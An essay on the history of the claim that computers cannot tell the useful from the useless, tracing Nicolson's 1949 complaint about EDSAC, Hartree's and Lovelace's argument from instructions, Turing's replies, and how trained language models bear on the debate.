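# Whether machines can judge what is useful: an argument of the 1940s and its later forms

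## The 1949 complaint that a calculator cannot tell the useful from the useless

Electronic computers came into use in the 1940s, and people objected almost at once that they calculate very fast but have no judgement. Judgement here means deciding what is worth having, asking or doing, rather than following a procedure somebody has already laid down. People still argue about whether machines can have it, now over artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write prose and prove theorems. The early versions of the argument concerned machines so simple that anyone with patience could follow every step, which makes the objection easier to understand.

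Harold Nicolson (1949) made this complaint in *Marginal Comment*, his column in the London weekly The Spectator, on 15 July 1949. He had read an article by Merrick Winn in the Star, an evening paper, about a new machine at Cambridge University, the Electronic Delay Storage Automatic Calculator (EDSAC). Nicolson was a former diplomat and member of parliament, bad at sums by his own account, and the machine impressed him. He praised its industry, precision and concentration, and its accuracy when it was working properly. But he was frightened that it was "unable to discriminate", by which he meant that it could not tell what is useful from what is not. He illustrated this with a story about engineers who set it to multiply by nought. He also worried about errors too large and too fast for anyone to check.

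Nicolson credited the warning to Winn. Sandra, a contributor to a mailing list of historians of computing, found Winn's article, dated 5 July 1949, among the press cuttings that EDSAC's chief engineer had kept. Its headline ended "It's A MECHANICAL BRAIN". This report relies on Nicolson alone for what the article said. By his account, Winn contradicted the headline, arguing mainly that the machine is *not* a mechanical brain, because it cannot think.

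Nicolson could accept mechanical help with census returns, electoral registers and perhaps social statistics. But he had heard that the Americans meant to use such machines on words, and that sonnets and speeches would follow. He ended by imagining a day when human inventiveness would first dominate and then destroy the capacity for thought. He wanted the machine kept away from anything that mattered because it could not tell the useful from the useless. Several of the people who built such machines offered the same limitation as reassurance.

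### The machine at Cambridge

EDSAC was a stored-program computer. According to the Whipple Museum's *The EDSAC and Computing in Cambridge*, people had to set up each calculation on earlier machines by physically moving switches and parts. EDSAC held its instructions, which its makers called orders, in the same electronic store as the numbers, so people could change the job by feeding in a different paper tape. Manchester University had run a small experimental stored-program computer eleven months earlier, but Ahmed (2013), in *Cambridge Computing*, counts EDSAC as the first to come into regular service. Maurice Wilkes led the project, with William Renwick as chief engineer.

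An order consisted of a letter and, usually, an address in the store. *Celebrating EDSAC*, from Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, lists eighteen kinds. The order A 20 added the number in location 20 to the accumulator, the register used for arithmetic. A 21 then added the number in location 21, and T 22 put the total into location 22 and cleared the accumulator. The orders E and G made the machine jump to another part of its program, depending on whether the number in the accumulator was negative. Z stopped the machine and rang a bell. Most of the others were for subtracting, multiplying, shifting, copying, reading and printing. A 20 worked the same way whether the number in location 20 was the load on a wing or the price of food.

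Nicolson wrote that teams of wranglers, Cambridge's name for its best mathematics graduates, had to reduce each problem to its elements before the machine could start. He was right about the work but somewhat overstated the standing of the people who did it. Once the laboratory opened a computing service in 1950, researchers punched their own programs on to tape, added copies of standard subroutines, and looked for their own mistakes. An operator hung the waiting tapes on a line with hooks and clips and took them down in order of priority, which depended on the importance of the work or of the person who had brought it. Students ran theirs in the middle of the night. So every day someone in that room was sorting the more useful work from the less useful.

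The service mattered greatly to the university. John Kendrew and Max Perutz, Andrew Huxley and Martin Ryle all acknowledged EDSAC when they accepted Nobel prizes. Nicolson's joke that the machine might one day work out his income tax nearly came true. The caterers J. Lyons & Co. helped to pay for EDSAC and based a business computer, LEO, on its design. The Birmingham Daily Gazette's *£150,000 Machine Can Almost Think* (1954) reported that by February 1954 LEO was calculating the wages of 1,700 bakery workers in just over forty minutes, a task that had taken about 225 hours of clerks' time.

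None of this had happened when Nicolson wrote. EDSAC was ten weeks old. Renwick (1949), in *The start of the EDSAC log*, noted that on 6 May it printed the squares of the numbers from 0 to 99 in 2 minutes 35 seconds. The next day the team tried to print a table of primes, but the program was incorrect. They ran a corrected one on 9 May, and by the afternoon the machine had printed the primes up to 4,759. Faults put it out of action from 28 May to 19 June. It was working again in time for a conference on calculating machines that opened in Cambridge on 22 June, the first of its kind in Britain according to Alton and Latham-Jackson (1982), in *Catalogue of the papers of William Renwick*.

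The primes make a good test of Nicolson's complaint. The printout had no mathematical value, because much longer tables of primes had been in print for decades, but it was valuable evidence that the machine worked. A person could see this only by knowing what the engineers wanted, and none of the instructions on the tape concerned that.

Nicolson's figures hold up fairly well. He gave the speed as 15,000 basic operations a minute, a figure the Daily Telegraph had printed in a headline a month before. Cambridge's department now gives about 650 instructions a second, or 39,000 a minute. Multiplication was slower than addition, though, and Nicolson's own time for multiplying two ten-figure numbers, a two-hundredth of a second, comes to 12,000 a minute. He also wrote that the machine was 15,000 times faster than the smartest brain, apparently using the same number twice. The department repeats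 an estimate that EDSAC raised productivity 1,500 times. Earlier reports in other newspapers were much less accurate. *Mechanical Brain*, a wire report of October 1947 in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, dated Wilkes's completion of the machine a year and a half too early and credited it with 100,000 calculations a minute. A day later, the Cambridge Daily News gave the figure as 1,000.

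Nicolson overstated the size of the store by at least a factor of two. He gave it room for 512 numbers of ten figures each, which was the planned capacity. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory describes 32 tubes of mercury, called tanks, each holding 32 short numbers of 17 binary digits. Two neighbouring short numbers could join to make one long number, equivalent to about ten decimal figures, so the whole store could hold 512 long numbers. But the tanks came in two batteries of sixteen, each holding 256 long numbers, and in May 1949 Renwick was still wiring up the first. He had started with four tanks, enough for 64 long numbers, and the second battery came later. Nicolson also said the machine had 3,500 valves. The laboratory puts the number at about 3,000, while the modern replica at Bletchley Park uses about as many as Nicolson said.

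These corrections do not affect the complaint. Even if EDSAC had been ten times faster and had its full store, the operator would still have had to decide whose tape to run next.

### Who else said it, and who disagreed

The contrast predates EDSAC. In his 1945 essay *As We May Think*, Vannevar Bush wrote that for mature thought "there is no mechanical substitute". Bush had directed the American government's wartime research and had earlier built the differential analyser, a famous calculating machine, so he was hardly sceptical of machines. He separated creative thought from essentially repetitive thought, and counted much more than adding up columns of figures as repetitive. He argued that whenever people combine facts by established logical rules, the only creative part is selecting the data and the process. The rest is manipulation, which a machine might as well do.

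This is a better-made claim than Nicolson's, since Bush says where the line falls. But it sits awkwardly with his prediction, a few paragraphs earlier, that future machines would select their own data by following instructions on a control card or film. He treats selecting data as the creative part of thinking, and also as something a machine will do once somebody has written down how. Perhaps he meant two sorts of selection, but he did not say how to tell them apart, and much of the later argument has been about how to do so.

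By 1950 the claim was common enough to appear in a mass-market magazine. *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), John Kobler's article in the Saturday Evening Post, quoted Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's Computation Laboratory. He said the machines "can't think any more than a stone" and that there would never be a substitute for the mathematician. Thomas J. Watson, the president of IBM, told readers that a machine only left the scientist more time for creative thinking. British radio carried similar claims. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, a history of the BBC's early talks on the subject, Jones (2016) quotes the physicist Donald MacKay telling listeners in June 1950 that a computer's opinions are not its own, that it lacks imagination, and that its purposes come from its designer. The mathematicians Douglas Hartree and Max Newman gave similar assurances. Alan Turing disagreed with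 them but conceded that most scientists probably considered "mechanical brain" a mere newspaper stunt.

According to a later recollection, computer people in those years were quick to declare that their machines did nothing but fast arithmetic. The recollection probably comes from Paul Armer, who wrote an essay on attitudes toward intelligent machines, but the attribution is uncertain, and statements from the time are better evidence anyway.

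The most thorough dissent came from Edmund Berkeley, a New York consultant who finished the preface to *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* two weeks before Nicolson's column appeared. Berkeley (1949) argued that because nobody could yet observe how a living brain thinks, thinking has to be defined by the behaviour that people call by that name. People say that someone adding 12 and 8 is thinking, and an adding machine can add. They say the same of someone who reads a signpost at a fork in the road and chooses left or right. A machine built by Bell Laboratories, by then at an Army laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, could similarly test whether a number was bigger than 3 and follow one process or another accordingly. Looking up 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo also counts as thinking, and a machine could store the map as a list and search it. Berkeley concluded that machines think,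 since they can calculate, conclude and choose.

I doubt that Berkeley and Nicolson disagreed about any of the facts, although on a first reading they flatly contradict each other. The signpost example supports this doubt.

Berkeley wrote that the traveller knows beforehand where he wants to go. The traveller compares the signpost with that destination. In the machine, the number 3 and the two processes take the place of the destination, and a programmer chose them. Berkeley assumed throughout that people would write out the whole program before pressing the start button. His definition of thinking covers getting to Kalamazoo but not deciding whether to go, and Nicolson had complained that EDSAC could not make that kind of decision.

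Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Post that computers remember, choose and correct their own mistakes, and that they might come to learn from experience. Claude Shannon of the Bell Laboratories, who had shown how a computer could play chess, said people would have to either admit that mechanised thinking was possible or narrow what they meant by thinking. MacKay's denial applied only to digital computers. He did not believe that the brain was one, and in his second talk he sketched another sort of machine, with electrical gates whose thresholds varied at random, which he thought could imitate people more convincingly.

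### Reasons for saying it

One explanation for why so many experts denied that their machines could think is that they were correcting the newspapers. The Times ran "An Electronic Brain" in November 1946 and "The Mechanical Brain" twice in June 1949. The Post reported that the phrase infuriated Aiken and many other builders, and Hartree objected to it on the air.

But some of the exaggeration that experts were correcting came from other experts, not from the newspapers. In the exchange that Sandra joined, the historian Allan Olley pointed out that Harvard had called Aiken's first machine a "super-brain" in its 1944 press release. Jones relates that Sir Charles Darwin, announcing the National Physical Laboratory's computer on the BBC in 1946, hoped it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American ones. Wilkes himself said that EDSAC might even solve philosophical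 problems too difficult for people, if a 1947 report reprinted in the South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life* can be trusted.

A second explanation is that people who sold or rented computers had to reassure their customers and their customers' employees. Watson's remark fits this, and the Post's caption under his photograph presented it as reassurance. The fear was real. Wiener warned in the same article that machines would devalue the human brain, at least for simpler and more routine decisions, and the Birmingham paper introduced LEO as a machine that could "almost think" and might put thousands of clerks out of work. The builders answered that computers would create jobs. This shows that the claim was convenient for Watson, but not that he made it for that reason. His customers also didn't seem nervous, since IBM's big machine in Manhattan, the SSEC, was booked six months ahead at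 $300 an hour.

Mathematicians may also have been guarding their own standing. Aiken's sentence about there being no substitute for the mathematician could be read that way, and so could Nicolson's picture of engineers playing tricks on EDSAC to prove the superiority of the human mind. But Aiken had high expectations of computers, and told the Post that the ultimate goal for them was to design other machines. Berkeley, who had spent ten months in Aiken's laboratory and thanked him warmly in his preface, came away with the opposite view, so the profession did not impose a single view.

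The Saturday Evening Post itself supplied a more ordinary explanation, which is that preparing a hard problem took a very high order of thinking, and the people who did it every day knew that. Kobler described a job for the Air Force, which wanted to know how fast a new four-engined bomber should fly to get the most miles from a gallon. Peter Young, one of Aiken's staff, spent two days working out which combinations of altitude, load and running engines to consider, correlating a hundred items of data and putting them on tape. The Harvard machine then produced 7,920 results in thirty-six hours. Young would have needed a month of work around the clock to do the same by hand. Someone with his job would naturally say that the machine does the arithmetic and he does the thinking. Professional pride might also have led him to say so, and the two reasons are hard to separate now, but a motive for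 making the claim would not show that it was false.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, what Nicolson, Bush and Aiken had in common comes to something like this:

1. A calculator's speed and accuracy serve only the operations that somebody has given it.
2. No amount of speed or accuracy in those operations amounts to telling the useful from the useless.
3. Unless something tells the useful from the useless, there is no reason to expect the results to be worth having.
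4. So a person must do it.

The complaint is hard to fault as a description of EDSAC in July 1949. The machine had run an incorrect program for primes on 7 May and a correct one on 9 May, and the two differed in what people had punched on the tape. The distinction between speed and usefulness is almost a matter of definition. If capability means how well a system carries out the tasks it is set, whatever their worth, then greater capability does not by itself include the ability to judge what is useful.

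The last step of the argument follows only if none of the operations given to the machine is itself a way of telling the useful from the useless, and nobody had shown that. The queue of paper tapes looks like a small counterexample. On later computers an operating system took over from the operator and used a scheduling rule to choose which job ran next. A defender of the argument will say that whoever wrote the rule did the judging, once, and the computer merely applies it. That seems right for a rule as crude as a priority number, but less obviously right for a rule whose results its author could not have foreseen. People also do not usually say that a clerk who follows office policy cannot tell an urgent letter from a circular.

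Nicolson wrote in the present tense, but Aiken said "never", which requires the much stronger premise that no arrangement of operations could ever amount to judgement. The difficulty of preparing problems in 1950 does not establish that premise. MacKay took a different approach on the BBC, explaining binary numbers and computer storage to show how elementary a computer's workings were. Jones objects that nobody knew how brains worked either, so a similar account of the brain's basic processes might have sounded just as unpromising.

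It is also unclear which person the conclusion refers to. Robert Seeber, co-inventor of the SSEC, fits it. A reporter wanted the machine to compute how long a pyramid club, a money-making craze of the time, would take to run through the world's population. Seeber decided that this was not a job for the SSEC and worked out the answer, thirty-two days, in ten minutes with a pencil. But IBM's mathematicians were also preparing to run a calculation from Los Alamos, which they called Problem Hippo, with no idea what it was for. The problem took thirty-six pages to state and needed nine million operations and 150 hours. Similarly, the Harvard group learned only after Hiroshima that one of its wartime problems concerned the atomic bomb. Neither group could have told whether the answers were useful. That judgement belonged to whoever had sent the problem, and the skilled staff who ran it did their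 work without making it, much as the machine did.

### What "discriminate" can mean

Nicolson's word was an unlucky one. British engineers used "discrimination" for a machine's choice of its next instruction by a test on a number, now usually called branching, and EDSAC could do that from the start. He plainly meant something else, but "telling what is useful" covers several abilities, and a machine might have some of them without the others. At least seven have figured in the argument:

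1. Choosing the next step. EDSAC jumps to a different order when the number in its accumulator is negative.
2. Noticing that a question or an answer makes no sense. A clerk asked to multiply a ten-figure number by nought writes down nought and asks what the joke is.
3. Picking the useful combinations out of many. A chess player looks seriously at three moves out of thirty.
4. Judging which results are interesting. A mathematician reads two correct theorems and wants to tell a colleague about only one of them.
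5. Choosing which problems to work on. A research student decides which question deserves the next three years.
6. Telling what is relevant in an ordinary situation. Someone who smells burning while laying the table goes to look at the oven and ignores the forks.
7. Having purposes, which the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had found wanting in machines a month before Nicolson's column. The baker wants the wages to be right because he has rent to pay, and LEO has no rent.

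## Choosing the next step, and the argument that machines only follow instructions

Nearly three years before Nicolson complained that EDSAC could not discriminate, Admiral Lord Mountbatten announced that machines would soon do so. He was the new president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers and had trained as a naval wireless specialist. The Institution's *On Coming of Age* (1946) records that some 450 members and guests heard him speak at the Savoy Hotel in London on 31 October 1946. The Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946) printed long extracts. Mountbatten said that ENIAC, the American electronic calculator, could work out in four seconds a projectile's path that took a mathematician about ten days. He added that many mathematical problems need "choice and discrimination", which a mathematician has from experience, and that engineers were designing machines to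 exercise "those hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgment". One of them, he said, could even play a rather mediocre game of chess. A New Zealand newspaper, the Press, carried the same claim on 4 November in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946).

Douglas Hartree protested in a letter to The Times, which printed it on 7 November under a heading that described "electronic brain" as a misleading term. In the letter's main sentence, quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), Hartree wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators. He later said he was objecting to the use of the phrase "electronic brain" in newspapers, even the more responsible ones.

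Five weeks later Hartree described the new machines on the BBC. They would be able to test an intermediate result, for instance by comparing it with another number, and use the outcome to determine what to do next. Jones reports that Hartree thought it fair to call this "a limited amount of judgement". He was therefore willing to use Mountbatten's word "judgement", but he objected to "brain" because the programmer had to settle in advance every course the machine might take.

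### How a machine chooses its next instruction

A computer normally follows its instructions in the order they are stored. In a BBC talk of May 1951, described from the transcript in Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004), Max Newman explained how a program can depart from that order. An instruction may send the machine back to instruction 25 to repeat part of its work. To stop it from repeating for ever, the programmer adds a conditional jump, or branch, which might tell the machine to go on to the next instruction if line 27 contains nought and otherwise to jump to instruction 12. Newman thought that the whole usefulness of computers came from repetition. If 100,000 operations needed 100,000 instructions, somebody would have to punch them all on tape and might as well do the sums with a pencil.

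Finding a square root shows what a branch does. Suppose that someone wants the square root of 20 and starts with a guess of 5. The guess is too big, so 20 divided by 5, which is 4, must be too small, and the average of the two will be nearer the truth than 5 was. The program runs like this:

1. Divide 20 by the guess.
2. Average the guess and the result, to get a new guess.
3. Work out how far the guess has fallen, and subtract 0.001.
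4. If what remains is negative, print the new guess and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the new guess.

| Round | Guess | 20 ÷ guess | New guess | Fall, less 0.001 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.499 | Back to step 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.444444 | 4.472222 | 0.026778 | Back to step 1 |
| 3 | 4.472222 | 4.472050 | 4.472136 | −0.000914 | Print and stop |

The answer is correct to six decimal places. The subtraction in step 3 is needed because EDSAC's jump orders tested only for a negative number, so the programmer had to express "is this close enough?" as a test of sign. If the first guess is 20 instead of 5, the machine repeats the loop six times instead of three, with no change to the instructions.

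This was discrimination in the engineers' sense. In his talk in the 1951 series, Hartree said that a machine could do much of "the discrimination and selection between alternative procedures" that a human computer (a person employed to calculate) would do on paper. Jones relates that Sir Charles Darwin of the National Physical Laboratory had described the same ability in his 1946 broadcast, with the example of a machine that did one thing if a result was greater than 7 and another if it was not. In this sense EDSAC could discriminate between 0.026778 and −0.000914, but it could not determine whether anyone needed the square root of 20.

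Newman disliked even the milder phrase "choosing alternatives", warning that it might make listeners picture the machine looking at line 27 and then faithfully doing as it was told. A computer follows its instructions as a train follows the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. Jones thinks the comparison could mislead, because anyone can know beforehand where the train will go, but people often can't know beforehand how a calculation will turn out.

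The judgement in the square-root program is in the choice of 0.001, not in the branch. A carpenter would be content with a much rougher answer, and someone grinding a lens might want a finer one. Whoever chose 0.001 had to have some idea of what the answer was for, and the machine then needed only to subtract it.

### The argument from instructions

After writing to The Times, Hartree discovered that Ada Lovelace had made his point a century earlier. *The early mathematical education of Ada Lovelace* (2023) relates that she studied calculus and higher mathematics with Augustus De Morgan in 1840–41. In 1843 she published a translation, with long notes of her own, of Luigi Menabrea's 1842 account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The preface to *Babbage's Calculating Engines* reports that Babbage considered Menabrea's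 account and Lovelace's notes to have dealt completely with the mathematical side of the subject.

She wrote in her notes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree quoted the remark in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, published in June 1949, a month before Nicolson's column. Gonçalves reproduces the passage in *Can machines think?*. Hartree wrote that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand and that the machine can only follow their instructions exactly. He added that this is true even when the instructions involve the faculty of "judgment", and so withdrew the word he had allowed in 1946.

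On the radio in 1951, Hartree repeated Lovelace's words again, but in his version the machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to perform. Lovelace did not write "only" in that sentence. She made the large promise that the engine could do anything people can spell out for it, and Hartree's change added that it could do nothing else. Her previous sentence, about not originating anything, does give his reading some support, and Turing, who noticed the change, admitted that the passage tempts one to read it that way.

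Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer carries out its instructions and does nothing else.
2. People wrote the instructions.
3. Whoever wrote the instructions made every judgement that comes from carrying them out.
4. So the computer makes no judgements.

Nobody in the dispute denied that a computer only carries out its instructions. It departs from them when it breaks down, and EDSAC in its early days typically ran for only minutes between breakdowns, but a breakdown isn't evidence of judgement.

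People did write the instructions in 1951, though more of them took part than Hartree's phrase "the programmer" suggests. Hartree himself explained that someone could program a standard process such as a square root once, and others could then use it in their own programs. Maurice Wilkes put the Cambridge library at about 150 of these subroutines. An astronomer who borrowed one for square roots relied on somebody else's decision about how accurate the answer should be, perhaps without knowing that anyone had made one. A program could also alter itself as it ran. Numbers and instructions looked the same in the store, so, as Newman said, the machine would add one line to another whether or not it would later use one of them as an instruction. By the end of a run the store might hold new instructions, which the machine had produced by following the ones people had punched.

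The weak premise is that the writer of the instructions made every judgement that comes from carrying them out. This is just about defensible for the square root, because the programmer didn't decide on six rounds but did provide for as many as necessary. For other programs, "provided for" means very little. Newman told his listeners that a program of moderate length can produce operations so tangled that even its author cannot predict their course, and that Lovelace's dictum therefore needs "to be received with some reserve".

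He gave no example, but a well-known arithmetic puzzle provides one. A program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111, and the number climbs as high as 9,232. The program is short and has one branch. Someone could write it correctly and understand every line, yet have no idea that 27 would behave so differently from its neighbours. By contrast, one of Turing's specimen programs of 1936, which Copeland and Proudfoot set out line by line in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, has four instructions and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, so anyone can tell that its thousandth digit will be 1.

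Ordinary mistakes also show this. Wilkes said that programmers checked a program carefully before running it, but some slips always got through. The EDSAC team had given every instruction in the faulty program for primes without knowing what they were telling the machine to do.

Hartree's argument doesn't work as he put it, but that doesn't show that machines have judgement. An outcome can be unforeseen without anyone or anything having weighed it up. Nobody supposes, for example, that the computer judged that 27 should take 111 steps.

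A defender of Hartree can use this to repair the argument. The defender can claim that the programmer supplied the standard for every decision, rather than that the programmer made every decision. In the square-root program the standard is 0.001, and a person chose it. The puzzle about 27 contains no standard of good or bad, so there was nothing to judge. This version allows for any number of surprises, and it is much harder to answer.

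### Turing's replies

Alan Turing, who had designed the National Physical Laboratory's computer, the ACE, replied to the argument before Hartree brought Lovelace into it. In a February 1947 lecture on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society, he granted that machines carry out only the processes people instruct them to, since anything else is a mistake. He also granted that people had so far used them as slaves, giving them jobs worked out in such detail that the user understood in principle what was going on all the time. But he asked whether people must always use them this way. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought a machine's ability to alter its own instructions would make this possible.

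In 1950 Turing returned to the argument in his paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", calling it Lady Lovelace's objection. One of his replies was that machines often surprised him. This is his weakest reply, because programs with mistakes in them are surprising too. A University of Birmingham page, *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace*, calls it peculiar of him to turn a remark about originating things into one about surprising him. That criticism seems fair, because Lovelace was writing about where a result comes from, which doesn't depend on whether Turing expected it.

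His other replies are better. He asked how anyone can be sure that his own original work did not just grow from a "seed planted in him by teaching", or come from applying well-known principles. This challenges the repaired argument. A mathematician gets most of his standards from his teachers, but people don't usually conclude that the teachers made all his judgements. If getting standards from others ruled out judgement, almost no one would be able to judge.

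It doesn't explain why a pupil should be a better comparison for a computer than a train is. Turing's answer was learning, and he proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. A teacher doesn't specify what a pupil will later decide. Examiners already ask questions face to face to find out whether someone understands a thing or has learnt it parrot fashion, and Turing suggested that an interrogator could do the same with a machine.

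Turing made the point about instructions most clearly on the BBC in May 1951, ten days after Hartree's talk. He agreed that a machine can certainly do only what we order it to do, but said "there is no need to suppose" that we know what we are doing when we give the orders, or what the consequences will be. If a program led to "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

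The 111 steps were unanticipated, and perhaps they are "interesting", but a person has to judge that. Turing was saying when he would give the machine credit for producing a result. He did not claim that the machine could tell an interesting result from a dull one, and Nicolson's complaint was about that ability.

Turing also set a limit on what should count as learning. In a talk of 1951 he said that a teacher could easily pick a machine's experiences so that it was bound to turn out as planned. He called this "a gross form of cheating" and thought it hardly better than hiding a person in the works. He was therefore closer to Hartree than he sounds, since he gave the teacher credit for any outcome the teacher had fixed.

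According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Anthony Oettinger wrote the first learning program at Cambridge in 1951. Later that decade, people argued about the same question in relation to Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved its own play.

### How far Hartree and Turing disagreed

Hartree and Turing had disagreed from the beginning. On the day The Times printed Hartree's letter, the Daily Telegraph reported interviews with both of them. Hartree said that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator, and that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Turing said that asking the machine a question would one day, possibly in thirty years, be as easy as asking a man.

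Gonçalves considers this date important because Turing, who had been writing about machine intelligence since at least December 1945, does not mention learning in any surviving record before early November 1946. Within about a fortnight he was discussing it in a letter to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, and by February it was central to his reply to people who say that machines only do what they are told. Gonçalves concludes that Hartree's objection helped turn Turing towards learning. He also reads a passage in Hartree's 1949 book as an answer to Turing's lecture. There Hartree conceded that someone might one day build equipment that would "think for itself", perhaps starting from something like a conditioned reflex, and called the question stimulating and exciting. He said only that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have this property.

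The second half of this account is easier to accept than the first, because Hartree's concession does read like a reply to somebody. The claim about Turing depends on what is missing from a fairly small set of papers, and in his 1947 lecture Turing says "it has been said" that machines follow instructions, without naming Hartree. Gonçalves claims only that Hartree's point helped to influence Turing. Another of his articles, *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, connects the dispute with what each man hoped computers would be used for. Hartree was thinking of physics, logistics, energy and warfare, where speed of calculation mattered most, and Turing of biology and cognition. This helps to explain why they emphasised different things, though it doesn't show which of them had the better argument.

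Given Hartree's concession, the gap between them is rather narrow. Both thought that the machines of 1949 did not learn but that later ones might. They disagreed about what would follow if they did. In 1951 Hartree said that playing chess would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking, but reminded his listeners that somebody still had to program the sequence of operations. He seems never to have asked whether that would be true of a machine that had learned to play.

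### When nobody writes the rules

That question arises in practice with modern language models. A model contains a very large number of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives it a stretch of text and has it compute a guess at the next word. The program compares the guess with the actual next word and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. People write the training program, choose the text and decide what counts as a better guess. Nobody writes a rule for when to use the subjunctive or how to end a letter of condolence, but the trained model can do both.

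A change to the square-root program shows on a small scale what has changed. Suppose nobody wants to decide on the limit of 0.001. Instead, users look at some old answers and mark each one as good enough or too rough. They reject answers where the guess fell by 0.02 or 0.004 in the last step, and accept those where it fell by 0.0009 or 0.0002. A short program then sets the limit halfway between the smallest fall they rejected and the largest they accepted, which is 0.00245. The machine will stop when the fall is below that limit, which no person chose. The users might not have been able to name a limit if asked, but their marks produced it, and somebody decided to use those marks.

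The sentence in Hartree's letter to The Times is still true if it refers to the arithmetic, because a computer running a language model does exactly the multiplications and additions its program specifies. But his 1951 claim that the criteria of any discrimination "have to be thought out and programmed in detail" is now false. In a trained model the criteria are spread over the numbers adjusted during training, and the people who trained it did not think them out. For the same reason, his 1949 remark that the designer and operator must do all the thinking beforehand does not hold for trained models, although he had limited it to the machines of his own day.

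Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who argued with Turing at Manchester in 1949, made a more careful claim, that a machine can perform any art automatically to the extent that people can specify its rules. Specifiable rules may well be sufficient for a machine to perform an art, but they have not turned out to be necessary. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, counts it as a scientific discovery that a system can master human language from patterns of use rather than handmade rules, and asks who would have said beforehand that using language takes no intelligence. He also names a second discovery, which he says Turing had conjectured. In 1950 Turing wondered whether minds and machines might be like an atomic pile, in which a disturbance dies away if the pile is below a certain size and keeps spreading if it is larger. Gonçalves sees something similar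 in how models generalise better once their data and computing power pass certain thresholds, though he warns that people tend to read too much into this.

Lovelace's defenders can still reply with the repaired version of the argument, which is that people no longer write the criteria but do supply the standard from which the criteria come. When a model is trained on text, that standard is the next word that some person actually wrote. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and behave in ways they have decided on. This further training resembles what Turing called cheating, because somebody has intended the form of the result, but the developers intend only a general manner of behaving, such as being helpful, and not the particular answer a model will give to a question they have never seen. School is much like this, and Turing's remark about the seed planted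 by teaching applies to the developers' training as well as it did to his own.

The strength of the defence depends on what "supply" means. If a standard counts as supplied by the programmer whenever it can be traced back to something people wrote or marked, then a machine's standards will always count as supplied, and so will every standard a student picked up from books. If it counts only when some person could have stated it beforehand, then the limit of 0.00245 was not supplied. Neither reading separates all computers from all people. Some other difference may do so, but Lovelace's remark about ordering the engine to perform does not identify one.

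The objection now also comes up in qualitative research, which includes work such as interpreting interviews. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) sorts the current complaints against using AI in this research under the headings of Turing's 1950 paper, and puts the complaint that machines only parrot what people tell them under Lovelace's. The paper suggests that Turing would have asked instead whether the system produces "novel, informative, useful analytical insights". A researcher could find that out by reading the output and keeping the good parts, but would not yet know whether the system could have told which parts to keep.

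## Noticing that a question or an answer makes no sense

Some questions and answers are so plainly wrong that a child would object to them. Nicolson's only example of EDSAC's failure to discriminate was of this kind. Nicolson wrote that the engineers, in their lighter moments, would have the machine multiply 7,924,765,893 by 0, and it would calculate "for hours of patient industry" without reaching an answer.

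His own figures make this very unlikely. At 5 milliseconds each, the machine could have done 720,000 long multiplications in an hour, and he gave no reason why multiplying by nought should take longer.

The way EDSAC multiplied doesn't supply a reason either. David Burnett-Hall, who programmed EDSAC in the 1950s, recalls in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2024) that it multiplied in hardware. To multiply in binary, a machine goes through the digits of one number, adding a shifted copy of the other for every 1 and nothing for every 0. Zero has no 1s, so there is nothing to add, and multiplying by it takes no longer than any other multiplication. A machine that multiplied by repeated addition might have behaved as Nicolson described if it added 0 to itself 7,924,765,893 times, which would take about a year at 15,000 operations a minute. But the same machine would need four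 months for the multiplication that he said took 5 milliseconds.

The story does fit division by nought on a mechanical desk calculator, which divides by subtracting over and over and counting the subtractions:

- For 12 ÷ 4, it works out 12 − 4 = 8, then 8 − 4 = 4, then 4 − 4 = 0. That makes three subtractions, so the answer is 3.
- For 12 ÷ 0, it works out 12 − 0 = 12, then 12 − 0 = 12, and so on. The remainder never shrinks, and the wheels turn until somebody stops them.

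EDSAC had no order for division. Burnett-Hall says that programmers used a subroutine that found the answer by repeated approximation, as the square-root program did. One common method for finding 1 ÷ *d* replaces each guess *x* with *x*(2 − *dx*). If *d* is 4, a guess of 0.3 becomes 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.249999. If *d* is 0, each guess is double the one before, and the guesses never settle. So dividing by nought might really have kept EDSAC busy, unless the subroutine included a check for it. Perhaps someone told Winn or Nicolson about a division and it became a multiplication in the retelling, but that is only a guess.

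The mix-up matters because multiplying by nought is pointless, not nonsensical. It has a correct answer, and a machine that prints 0 has made no mistake. To see the joke, the machine would have to know something about engineers. Dividing by nought has no answer, but it is the easier case for a machine, because a programmer who foresees the problem can add one test before the division and have the machine print an error message if the divisor is 0. Pocket calculators do this.

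### Wrong figures and absurd atoms

Charles Babbage heard a better version of the complaint but didn't recognise it as one. In his memoirs, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), he wrote that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. He could not understand what confusion of ideas would lead anyone to ask this.

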